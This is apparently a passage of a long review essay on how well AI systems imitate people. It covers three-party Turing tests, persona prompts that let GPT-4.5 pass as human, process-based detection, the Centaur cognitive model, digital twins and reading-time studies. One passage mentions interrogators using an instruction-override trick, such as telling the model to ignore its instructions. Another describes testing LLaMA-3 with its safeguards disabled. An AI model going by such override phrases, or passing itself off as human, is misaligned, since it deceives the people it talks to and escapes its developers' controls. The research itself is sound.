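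A more extreme case is a person who encrypts a message with a one-time pad, a secret list of random shifts, one for each letter. Guerzhoy uses this example to show that hiding part of the data can make prediction impossible, since nobody without the pad can predict the next letter of the encrypted message. Imitating the message is still easy. Missing information exposes an imitator only if the judge has that information, and a judge with neither the pad nor the original message cannot tell random letters from the encrypted ones.

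Writers also leave out the steps they took to reach a result. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper may type only the answer. Guerzhoy notes that learning may become easier if the data include these steps. Missing steps matter most for process imitation. A published essay doesn't show which paragraph the author wrote first or which ideas she abandoned, so a model could match finished essays perfectly without learning how people write them.

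Written records also leave out much bodily experience, because people rarely write down what everyone with a body already knows, such as what their toes do when they stand on one leg with their eyes closed. If a judge asked about this, a person could try it and report the result, but a model trained on text would have to find the answer in what somebody has written, or infer it. Recordings of movement, touch and heart rate could fill part of this gap, so it is a limit of learning from text rather than a limit in principle. The gap matters less in a typed test, where the machine only has to match what people say about their toes, than in a physical test, where a robot would have to balance on one leg.

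### Predicting people can be harder than being one

These gaps suggest that a model trained on human text will know less than people do. But the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it.

One of his examples is a web page that lists pairs of prime numbers, each preceded by their product. A line might read "829,348,951 = 7,919 × 104,729". The page's author only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model that predicts text from left to right is given the product first and has to work out its prime factors to predict the rest. For primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer. A forger could avoid this problem and still write a convincing page by choosing the primes first, as the author did.

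Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist writes the results section of a paper after doing the experiment, and a journalist reports events after they happen. To predict their words with confidence, a model would have to foresee the results or events they describe. Yudkowsky concluded that nothing in the task of predicting human text limits a model's ability to that of the people who wrote it.

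Yudkowsky was describing what perfect prediction would require, and training may not achieve it. His argument also means that a machine could imitate people very well without predicting perfectly. If a judge types 829,348,951 and asks for its prime factors, most people will reply that they have no idea, and a machine can easily learn to say the same. A model that cannot factor large numbers will always have a higher loss than a perfect predictor on pages like the one he described, but a judge in conversation would never notice. The loss combines these harmless errors with the ones that would reveal the machine, so a developer cannot tell from the loss alone how much of the remaining error matters for imitation.

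## How often do people mistake today's systems for humans?

The most direct way to find out whether a model's remaining errors give it away is to have people judge whether it is human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports such a test for typed conversation. It is the published version of their 2025 preprint and adds a longer test and a newer model.

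### Five minutes of typed chat

The participants were 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the hidden human. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine in side-by-side windows for up to five minutes. A system's win rate is the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human instead of the real person. The table shows the results of 1,023 games.

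| System | Instructions | Win rate overall | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta) | Persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Basic | 21% | 17% | 25% |

The basic instructions told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included the rules, some recent news and a few facts that the human players would know. The persona instructions added that the model should play a young, fairly introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

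Adding the persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. With only the basic instructions, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, but with the persona it was judged human more often than real people were. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so.

Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study, so the results show how well a model can imitate people when given well-chosen instructions, not how it usually behaves. GPT-4o never received the persona in these games, so its 21 per cent does not show how well it can imitate people. In an easier version of the test, the judge talks to a single hidden player, with no real person for comparison. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports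 that judges in such a test took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time. With a persona, GPT-4o later reached 77 per cent.

Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks such as slang aren't enough to win a three-player game, because the machine must seem more human than the actual person in the other window. For output imitation, it doesn't matter whether a machine succeeds through style or substance. But success that depends on style may not last, because judges can learn to suspect players who use slang and seem introverted.

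### Why 73 per cent is not a perfect score

If interrogators could not tell the two players apart, they would have to guess, and the machine would win half the time. GPT-4.5 won 185 of its 254 games, far too many to be luck. The interrogators were picking up on a real difference between the players, but they usually took the machine for the human. Someone who reversed every verdict would have identified the machine 73 per cent of the time. By the formula for the best possible judge, that requires a total variation distance of at least 0.46 between what an interrogator sees with the person in the left-hand window and with the person in the right-hand one.

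Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that the test measures how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or fails to fit their idea of an AI. Real people don't always match the interrogator's idea of a human, so if two strangers played against each other, one might win well over half the time because of their personality or the way they write. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human players might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

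GPT-4.5's score could therefore come from perfectly imitating one unusually convincing person, but not from perfectly imitating the participants as a group. Participants competing against one another would average exactly 50 per cent, because every win for one is a loss for another.

A score near 50 per cent also does not prove that a machine is indistinguishable from people. LLaMa's 56 per cent is an average of two different results, since Prolific participants chose it more often than the real person and undergraduates chose it less often. A machine would also average 50 per cent if it always fooled half of the judges and never fooled the rest, or if the judges paid no attention. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for inattention, and judges correctly chose the person over ELIZA 77 per cent of the time.

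### What the interrogators looked for

Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of these games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, although Turing had expected questions about arithmetic, chess and poetry. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the player's writing style, such as a typing error (27 per cent), or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent), though some said only that they could "just tell".

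Popular questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because the models' training text is full of descriptions of what it is like to be in love or feel the wind. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Few people did this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

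Some people chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Its 23 per cent score therefore partly reflects people's expectation that machines will be polite.

The undergraduates were better judges than the Prolific participants. Shared knowledge may have helped them, since a student can ask another student about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time. Age, use of chatbots and self-reported knowledge of language models did not consistently predict who would judge well.

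### Tripling the time

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 more people from Prolific. All 396 games lasted the full 15 minutes, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers replaced it with the newer GPT-5 and kept the same persona. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

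GPT-5's score is much lower than the 76 per cent that GPT-4.5 achieved with Prolific participants, but the extra time is only one possible reason. The model was different, and the researchers had chosen the persona by testing it on other models. LLaMa gives a cleaner comparison because the model, persona and source of participants stayed the same. Its win rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent, which suggests that the longer conversations helped the interrogators, although a difference of this size could be chance. (Oddly, the fall also brought LLaMa closer to the score of a perfect imitator.)

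Small differences should add up over a longer conversation, but within the 15-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

### Captions, colours and eye movements

In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, not just conversation. They then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most of these tests, a judge saw a single answer or read a finished conversation, and said whether it came from a human or a machine without being able to ask questions.

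An earlier manuscript of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the results for each task. In the table below, the first percentage in each pair is how often judges correctly identified human answers, and the second is how often they correctly identified machine answers. Guessing would give 50 per cent for both.

| Task | What people and machines produced | Human judges | Trained programs |
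|---|---|---|---|
| Image captioning | A sentence describing a picture | 67% / 46% | 72% / 83% |
| Word association | One word in response to another | 58% / 47% | Much better than human judges |
| Conversation | A typed chat between two speakers | 66% / 47% | 65% / 67%, from single sentences |
| Colour estimation | The main colour of a picture | 55% / 61% | Worse than human judges |
| Object detection | Three things visible in a picture | 53% / 63% | 90% / 72% |
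| Attention prediction | Eye movements over a picture | 63% / 50% | 79% / 80% |

Averaging the two percentages gives an overall accuracy between 53 and 58 per cent on every task. In the language tasks, judges attributed slightly more than half of the machines' answers to humans.

These averages combine very different systems. Some were general language models, while others did a single job. One colour program only calculated the average colour of the picture, yet it fooled judges 34 per cent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues gave all six tasks to GPT-4o without special training, judges' accuracy ranged from 44 to 56 per cent. It was lowest for naming objects, where people were again wrong more often than right.

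A score near 50 per cent means little if people are bad at the judging task, and few people have seen a plot of someone's eye movements. As a check, the researchers laid eye movements recorded on one picture over a different picture, and judges were right only 50 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose to 82 per cent when the "eyes" stayed fixed on one random spot. The result for eye movements may therefore reflect the judges' inexperience as much as the quality of the imitation.

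### Programs see differences that people miss

Most of the AI judges were support vector machines, a simple type of program that learns to separate two groups of examples. For captions, the program received each sentence as a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, and was not given the picture. It was still right 78 per cent of the time on average, compared with 57 per cent for people who could see the picture. By the formula for the best possible judge, the total variation distance between human and machine captions is at least 0.13 based on the human results and at least 0.55 based on the program's, so an experiment with human judges alone would have badly underestimated the difference.

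When two copies of Blenderbot, an older chatbot, talked to each other, judges called the conversation human 67 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for conversations between real people. Yet the program identified Blenderbot's sentences more easily than those of any other language model in the conversation task. Blenderbot apparently had habits that people did not notice but that a program could learn.

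The comparison favours the programs, however, because they learned from a large set of labelled answers, while most human judges had no training. Zhang and colleagues also gave people and a program the same small number of examples. People then did better than the program on captions and colours, and about equally well on conversations. The program still did better on word association, objects and eye movements. Programs also did worse when judging AI systems that were missing from their training examples. They still beat people on captions and word association, but did slightly worse than people on conversation.

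A detector that works on one model's conversations may fail on the next model's, because the difference it learned to recognise, though real, may be specific to the first model.

### Good imitators are not always good performers

The published abstract reports minimal correlation between how well a system imitates people and how well it performs on standard measures. The detailed comparison covers only image captioning, where the usual scores measure how closely a caption's wording matches captions people wrote for the same picture. A model called GIT scored higher than one called BLIP, but judges more often mistook BLIP's captions for human ones. Other pairs of models were about equally convincing despite quite different scores.

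This is good evidence that a high captioning score doesn't guarantee a convincing caption, but weak evidence about AI systems in general, since it comes from one task and a handful of models. Regardless of this evidence, a more accurate system can be worse at imitating people. If a picture shows a half-hidden dog that most people take for a wolf, a system that answers "wolf" imitates them better than one that correctly answers "dog".

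Some researchers would rather stop using imitation to measure AI. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* that calls for new ways to evaluate AI because the idea of human-like intelligence still shapes how people discuss its progress.

### Questions, longer talks and expert judges

Judges can spot a machine much more easily by questioning it than by reading its conversations. Zhang and colleagues also built a phone app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, for up to 20 exchanges. Judges identified the machine every time, even when the researchers asked the human players to pretend to be machines. GPT-3.5 had been one of the better imitators when judges only read its conversations. Under questioning, it sometimes identified itself as an AI and refused to answer, and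 it could discuss advanced chemistry too easily to seem human.

The researchers repeated the test with LLaMA-3-70B, a newer model from Meta, after disabling its safeguards. In 188 games with 28 people, judges were no longer always right, though they became more accurate as the number of exchanges grew. GPT-3.5's failure therefore doesn't extend to all language models. It came partly from training that made the model reveal itself, so it is weak evidence of how well the model could have imitated people.

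Experts may also be better at spotting machines. Zhang and colleagues gave their tests to 33 AI experts, who recognised machines' answers more often than other people did but were no better at recognising human ones. Jones and Bergen found that knowledge of language models did not help their interrogators, perhaps because the interrogators rated their own knowledge, and someone who uses chatbots every day may never have studied how they fail. Jones and Bergen propose tests that last an hour or more, with experts in AI or psychology, rewards for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a short period of practice with feedback brought only small improvements, none statistically significant.

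A long-running bet shows what a more formal test might look like. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) explains the rules. As quoted in the prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, the rules require at least three trials per session, and in each trial the judges conduct a set of interviews and then vote.

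The bet is still open despite Jones and Bergen's results, because a machine has to pass under the bet's own rules. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 85 per cent chance that one would do so in time (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). At that time, they also estimated that an AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test in May 2029 (Metaculus, 2022). The preprint reporting GPT-4.5's 73 per cent had already been out for months, so forecasters evidently expected a stricter test to take a few more years.

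A demanding test needs many verdicts as well as long interviews, because a small panel can easily give the wrong result. But long interviews are expensive, which tends to limit the number of judges. If each of three judges has an 80 per cent chance of identifying a machine, the machine will still fool at least two of them about one time in ten. If a developer can enter the test repeatedly, a machine that most judges would recognise may eventually pass.

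### Voice and physical presence

Speech would let judges hear tone, breathing, hesitation and laughter, which typing hides. A machine would also have to decide when to speak, and its timing would be harder to disguise, because people on the telephone usually answer within a fraction of a second and sometimes talk over each other.

A machine imitating a particular person also has to match that person's voice. Anna's sister would notice the wrong voice before she noticed a wrong opinion. Engineers can solve much of this problem by copying the voice from recordings, as the researchers in California did for the man who could no longer speak, but they would still have to reproduce how Anna pauses, interrupts and laughs at her sister's jokes.

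Extra evidence can mislead real judges, as ELIZA's rudeness did, though it would never make the best possible judge less accurate, because that judge could ignore it. A warm, natural voice might make people less suspicious of replies that would look odd on a screen. A machine could therefore pass as human more often on the telephone than in typed chat, even though the call contains more evidence against it.

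A physically present machine would also have to imitate human faces, gestures and movement. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence between the Human Brain and Artificial Neural Networks* describes an "embodied Turing test", which requires an AI system to deal with the physical world as skilfully as a living creature does. This mainly tests ability. A robot could carry a full cup of tea across a crowded room without spilling any and still move in a way that nobody would mistake for a person's.

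## Do today's systems reproduce how people think and how they differ?

When a judge in a typed chat mistakes GPT-4.5 for a person, that doesn't show how the model produced its replies or whether it could reproduce the variety of a whole population. Psychologists have long studied how people approach tasks and how much they vary, and researchers now apply the same methods to language models.

### Equal scores, different steps

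Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, tried to tell people from machines by how they work through a task, and called this a "Process Turing Test". They gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to AI agents, which are language models that can use a computer, in this case by receiving screenshots and replying with actions such as where to click. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 50 runs.

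Each task produced a score and several process measures. In one task, the player draws cards from four decks, some riskier than others, and the score depends on their winnings. The process measures include how often the player stays with a deck after a win or leaves it after a loss, and how widely they try the decks early on.

On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's. For each task, Rmus and colleagues trained a program to distinguish agents from people and measured its performance by AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen human run as more human than a randomly chosen agent run, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On those 13 tasks, the average AUC was 0.55 when the program saw only the scores and 0.88 when it saw the process measures.

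An AUC also puts a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV), because the AUC can't exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2. An AUC of 0.55 requires a distance of at least 0.05, and an AUC of 0.88 requires at least 0.51.

Two of the tasks were CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to block bots by asking visitors to click every picture of a certain object. People and agents did equally well, but the order in which they clicked the pictures distinguished the agents from the people.

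All these measures come from visible behaviour. They give the judge more detail than a score does, but they can't show what happens inside a brain or a neural network.

The study probably underestimates how well the agents could have imitated people. The sample instructions in the paper don't ask them to behave like people, and giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its success in typed chat. In another task, players turn over tiles to find out which of two rows has the higher average. People learned that they would lose points for each tile, but the agents' instructions, as printed, don't mention a penalty. An agent that turned over too many tiles might only have been following its instructions. Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of Human, which presumably benefits if tests like this work, so an independent replication would be valuable.

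### Training helps most on familiar tasks

Rmus and colleagues also compared several models on three of the tasks that they could present as text. For each process measure, they calculated the distance between the model and people as the difference between their averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If a measure follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a judge who sees only that measure can correctly tell the model from a person about 80 per cent of the time at a distance of 1.65, but only 54 per cent at 0.22.

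| System | Average distance from people | Runs that a program took for human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | 0% |
| Centaur, a model trained on many psychology experiments | 0.44 | 44% |
| Models trained on people's choices in the same task | 0.40 | 42% |
| Models trained to match people's process measures in the same task | 0.22 | 66% |
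| The same process-trained models on a different task | 0.66 | 20% |

Training models directly on the process measures worked best, but much of the benefit was limited to those measures. When the program judged the models on other measures from the same task, it classified only 39 per cent of their runs as human. On a different task, the models did worse than Centaur. A developer who knows which habits a judge will look for can train a model to reproduce them, but the judge can then look for something else.

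A model can do well in one column and poorly in the other. One of the five process-trained models fooled the program in 90.5 per cent of its runs, although it was the furthest of the five from people's averages. The program had learned to tell people from ordinary language models, so a model can fool it by losing the signs of an ordinary language model without becoming much like a person.

### Centaur and its ten million choices

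Centaur is the most ambitious attempt so far to build one model of human behaviour across many tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next, and fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. Training took about five days on a single AI chip.

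The researchers tested Centaur on the tenth of participants they had left out of its training. Its average loss on their choices was 0.44 nats, equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of 64 per cent. The loss was 0.58 nats (56 per cent) for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 nats (57 per cent) for existing models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

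Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on three experiments that were missing from its training data. The first was a familiar task with a new story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships. The second offered three options where similar experiments in the training data had offered two. The third tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of training. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama in all three, and better than a specialised model in the two that had one for comparison.

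The specialised models were at some disadvantage in these comparisons. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, but here each model used one set of parameter values for everyone, while Centaur could adapt to each person based on their earlier choices.

However, the data included no other information about the participants, such as their age or personality. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments lean heavily towards learning and decision-making, and towards participants from rich Western countries.

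### Predicting a choice and making one

Suppose someone playing two slot machines sticks with the same one 95 per cent of the time and switches only when it stops paying. A program that always predicts they will repeat their last choice will be right 95 per cent of the time. But if the program plays by itself, it will never switch. It imitates the player badly despite predicting them well, because it misses the few switches that show how they learn.

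*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in Centaur. In its version of the slot-machine task, one machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did. But when Centaur played by itself, with its own choices added to the record, it adapted to the swap less reliably than Llama, and in some runs it never switched machines. This test is weaker evidence than the paper's other two because its comparison data came from a standard mathematical model of learning rather than from people.

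Their second test used a task from Centaur's training data. Players make either one free choice or six, and people explore more when they have six, because they can use what they learn in later choices. When Centaur played the task itself, it did not explore more with six choices. In the third test, players have to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the right one. This fits the results of Rmus and colleagues, in which Centaur differed most from people on card sorting.

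Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, with better results. On the exploration task, it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8) and appeared to explore about as much. On another task, some people repeat what worked, some plan ahead, and others mix the two, and different runs of Centaur varied in the same way. Binz's and Namazova's groups disagree about the exploration task partly because they measured different things. Namazova and colleagues' measure is more demanding, because a player can earn a human-like total without changing strategy when people do.

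A perfect predictor would not have this problem, but Centaur's predictions are approximate. In the prediction test, each prediction starts from a record of what a real person did. When Centaur plays alone, one odd choice of its own can lead to a situation people rarely get into, where its next prediction may be worse.

### Does Centaur model the mind?

Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human thought. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, critics led by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers reply that the model lacks even the most basic limits of the human mind. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh describe one of their tests, which used longer lists of digits than those on which Centaur had matched people well. Centaur repeated up to 64 digits perfectly, whereas most people manage about seven. It also recalled either a whole list or none of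 it, while people usually forget some digits and swap others. According to Science (2025), critics also objected that its reaction times were superhuman.

This is strong evidence against process imitation. It also matters for output imitation, because a judge who knew about the test could expose Centaur with one long list of numbers.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions it reads. They chose the four tasks on which it had done best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to press J every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except the list of choices, it still did better on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, and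 does not truly understand the task.

The false instruction is a less convincing test than it seems. Centaur had to predict a person whose record showed that they did not always press J, so the instruction was a poor guide to that person's choices. Centaur also did significantly worse without the original instructions, so its predictions depended partly on them. The result with only the list of choices is stronger evidence against Centaur. If a model can beat the specialised ones without a description of the task, beating them is poor evidence that it has captured how people think about the task.

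*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) describes Centaur as at most "weakly equivalent" to people, meaning that it matches their choices without arriving at them in the same way. Even that may overstate the similarity, given how Centaur behaves when it plays alone. Bowers and his colleagues add that even successful prediction would not explain the mind. That is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory, but a machine could imitate people closely without explaining anything about them.

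### Simulating a thousand particular people

Centaur was built from people's choices, with almost no information about the people themselves. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to imitate particular individuals. They recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. In the latest version of the study, the researchers give each participant's material to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ask it to answer as that person would.

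The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The researchers withheld each person's answer to the question being tested and removed questions that overlapped too closely with others. When they asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later, only 79.5 per cent of the answers were the same.

| Method | Answers matched | Share of people's own 79.5% | Share of the gap closed |
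|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Claude with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude with the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

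Researchers often report the third column. The 85 per cent figure for which an earlier version of Park's study became known was a ratio of this kind. Such ratios overstate how well a simulation knows individuals, because a program that gives everyone the most common answer scores 75 per cent. The last column therefore measures how far a simulation gets from that program's score towards matching people as well as they match themselves. For Claude with the two-hour interview and surveys, the result is (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 67 per cent.

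### Why the noise ceiling is higher than people's own score

The noise ceiling, the best score any model could get, is probably higher than 79.5 per cent. If Anna answers "yes" to a question nine times out of ten, at random, the best model always predicts "yes" and is right 90 per cent of the time, but two of her own answers match only 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

If all the questions had yes-or-no answers, 79.5 per cent agreement could mean a ceiling anywhere from 79.5 to about 88 per cent. It would be at the bottom of this range if people were perfectly consistent on some questions and tossed a coin on the others. It would be at the top if they were equally inconsistent on all of them. (This assumes that people neither remember their first answers nor really change their minds within two weeks.)

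For imitation, though, people's own score is the right target. A perfect imitation of Anna would vary its answers as she does, so it would match her real answer only 82 per cent of the time. If a simulation scored 88 per cent on Park's survey, it would predict people better than a perfect imitation of them could. A judge who asked the simulation the same questions twice might notice it was too consistent.

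A score of 79.5 per cent would not prove the imitation was perfect either. A simulation could get some people's opinions wrong and still reach that score by never varying its answers.

### When the questions are new

Companies already sell "digital twins", language models supplied with information about a particular person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, abilities and preferences. They then invited the people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article.

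The twins' average accuracy was 74.8 per cent. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. A language model with no personal information scored 73.4 per cent, and random answers scored 62.9 per cent. Random answers score so well because the measure gives partial credit for near misses. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the twin gets 83 per cent.

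Correlation is more revealing here because it measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The full twins averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins given only demographic facts. The extra information helped, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

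Park and colleagues' simulations did much better, probably in part because they had an easier test and a better language model. Someone's views on religion and the family, as told in an interview, are a good guide to their answers to survey questions on similar subjects, but a weaker guide to how they will react to a hiring algorithm. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality questionnaires. Many of the models it tested had low average errors only because their predictions stayed close to the population average, which is a safe guess for most people but a bad one for anyone unusual.

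In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to answer a harder question, whether a model can apply one person's way of thinking to a new subject. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers, gave models each researcher's earlier work and asked them to reason about that researcher's most recent topic. Another language model rated the results from 1 to 5 for features such as how the researcher frames problems and which approaches they avoid.

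With no information about the researcher, Llama 3.1 averaged 3.09 across the five features. Adding the researcher's earlier work raised the average only to 3.12, while adding a different researcher's work lowered it to 2.88. Even when given the researcher's actual reasoning on the new topic, the model averaged only 3.71, so a score of 5 was not a realistic target. The model had apparently picked up little of each person's style that carried over to a new topic. But published papers are a poor record of how people think, because researchers tidy up their reasoning before publishing. The ratings also depend on another machine's judgement.

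### Too alike and too rational

A simulated population has to give each answer as often as people do, but its members don't have to match particular people. *SimBench* (2025) tested 45 language models on this using 20 human datasets. A model scored 100 if it reproduced the distribution of people's answers exactly, and 0 if it did no better than assuming every answer was equally common. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0.

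*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports results for newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, whose answers differed from people's by a total variation distance of about 0.06 on opinion surveys and 0.03 on a set of new questions. At a distance of 0.06, a judge who saw one answer could correctly say whether it came from a person or the model at most 53 per cent of the time.

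That is close, but a small distance can be easy to achieve. On another set of questions in the study, giving every group the national figures produced a distance of only 0.056, compared with 0.045 for the study's own model. Matching one question at a time also ignores how answers are related. Suppose half of people support a new road, half support a new tax, and the two opinions are unrelated. In a simulated population, half might support both and half neither. The distance would be 0 for each question alone but 0.5 for the pair, because half of real people support just one of the two and nobody in the simulation does.

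Park and colleagues found distortions of this kind when they gave Claude only demographic facts about people. The simulated people varied too little, and their opinions correlated too strongly with one another and with their politics. Adding the interviews and surveys removed 57 per cent of the error in how much answers varied and 60 per cent of the error in how strongly they correlated. The simulations still contained too few people with unexpected combinations of views.

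Simulated people are also too rational, and the interviews and surveys did not help with this. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to share with a stranger. A player who cares only about money keeps all of it, but many real people share. Across five such games, the simulations' choices were closer than people's to the ones that earn the most. The average error was 0.27 with demographic facts alone and 0.29 with the interviews and surveys, while people's own repeat choices differed by 0.21. Peng and colleagues also found that their twins were too rational. Someone's life story may not reveal how much money they would give to a stranger, and without that information a model seems to default to the choice that pays best.

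## Do more capable systems become more like people?

The simulated people in Park's and Peng's studies were too rational, which suggests that a system can get worse at imitating people as it gets better at making choices. If that is common, nobody can predict imitation from a forecast of AI capability. Models might surpass every human mathematician and still not pass for human, and they might become better imitators even if their mathematics stopped improving. Zhang and colleagues found minimal correlation between performance and imitation, but their detailed comparison covered only image captions. Researchers have studied the question for longer in reading, vision and neuroscience.

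### Word predictions and reading times

Readers slow down at words they don't expect. A language model's surprisal at a word is its loss on that word, so it is high when the model gave the word a low probability. If a model's predictions match readers' expectations, its surprisal should help predict how long they spend on each word.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used reading times from 181 people who read ten stories and eye movements from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. They first predicted these times from simple facts such as word length, then added each model's surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word is according to the model, and measured how much the predictions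 improved. In all three model families, the improvement shrank with each increase in model size.

Earlier studies had found the opposite, but with weaker models. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training text. With more training, they kept getting better at predicting text but got worse at predicting reading times.

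Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, blame two kinds of superhuman memory. The first is memory of the training text. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion. A model therefore predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers don't. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) found that the harm from size was greatest for the rarest words, which supports this explanation.

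The second is memory of the current text. A model can draw on thousands of earlier words without forgetting any, and may be able to keep several readings of a sentence open at once. People stumble over "The old man the boat" because they first take "man" for a noun, but models predict that the sentence will be only mildly difficult to read.

However, these studies compare models with readers, and a model trained on text learns to imitate writers. Whoever wrote the sentence about Elvis knew where he was born, so a model that expects "Tupelo" may imitate the writer better and the reader worse. A poor fit to reading times therefore doesn't show that larger models write less like people, though it would matter in a test that let the judge see how long each player spent on each word.

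Recent work confirms the decline in some cases but not others. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found it again in the eye movements of 470 people but explain it differently. Readers usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, probably before they have fully made sense of what came before it. Their reading times may therefore depend mostly on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous one. Models fitted reading times best at the stage of training when their predictions were closest to these statistics.

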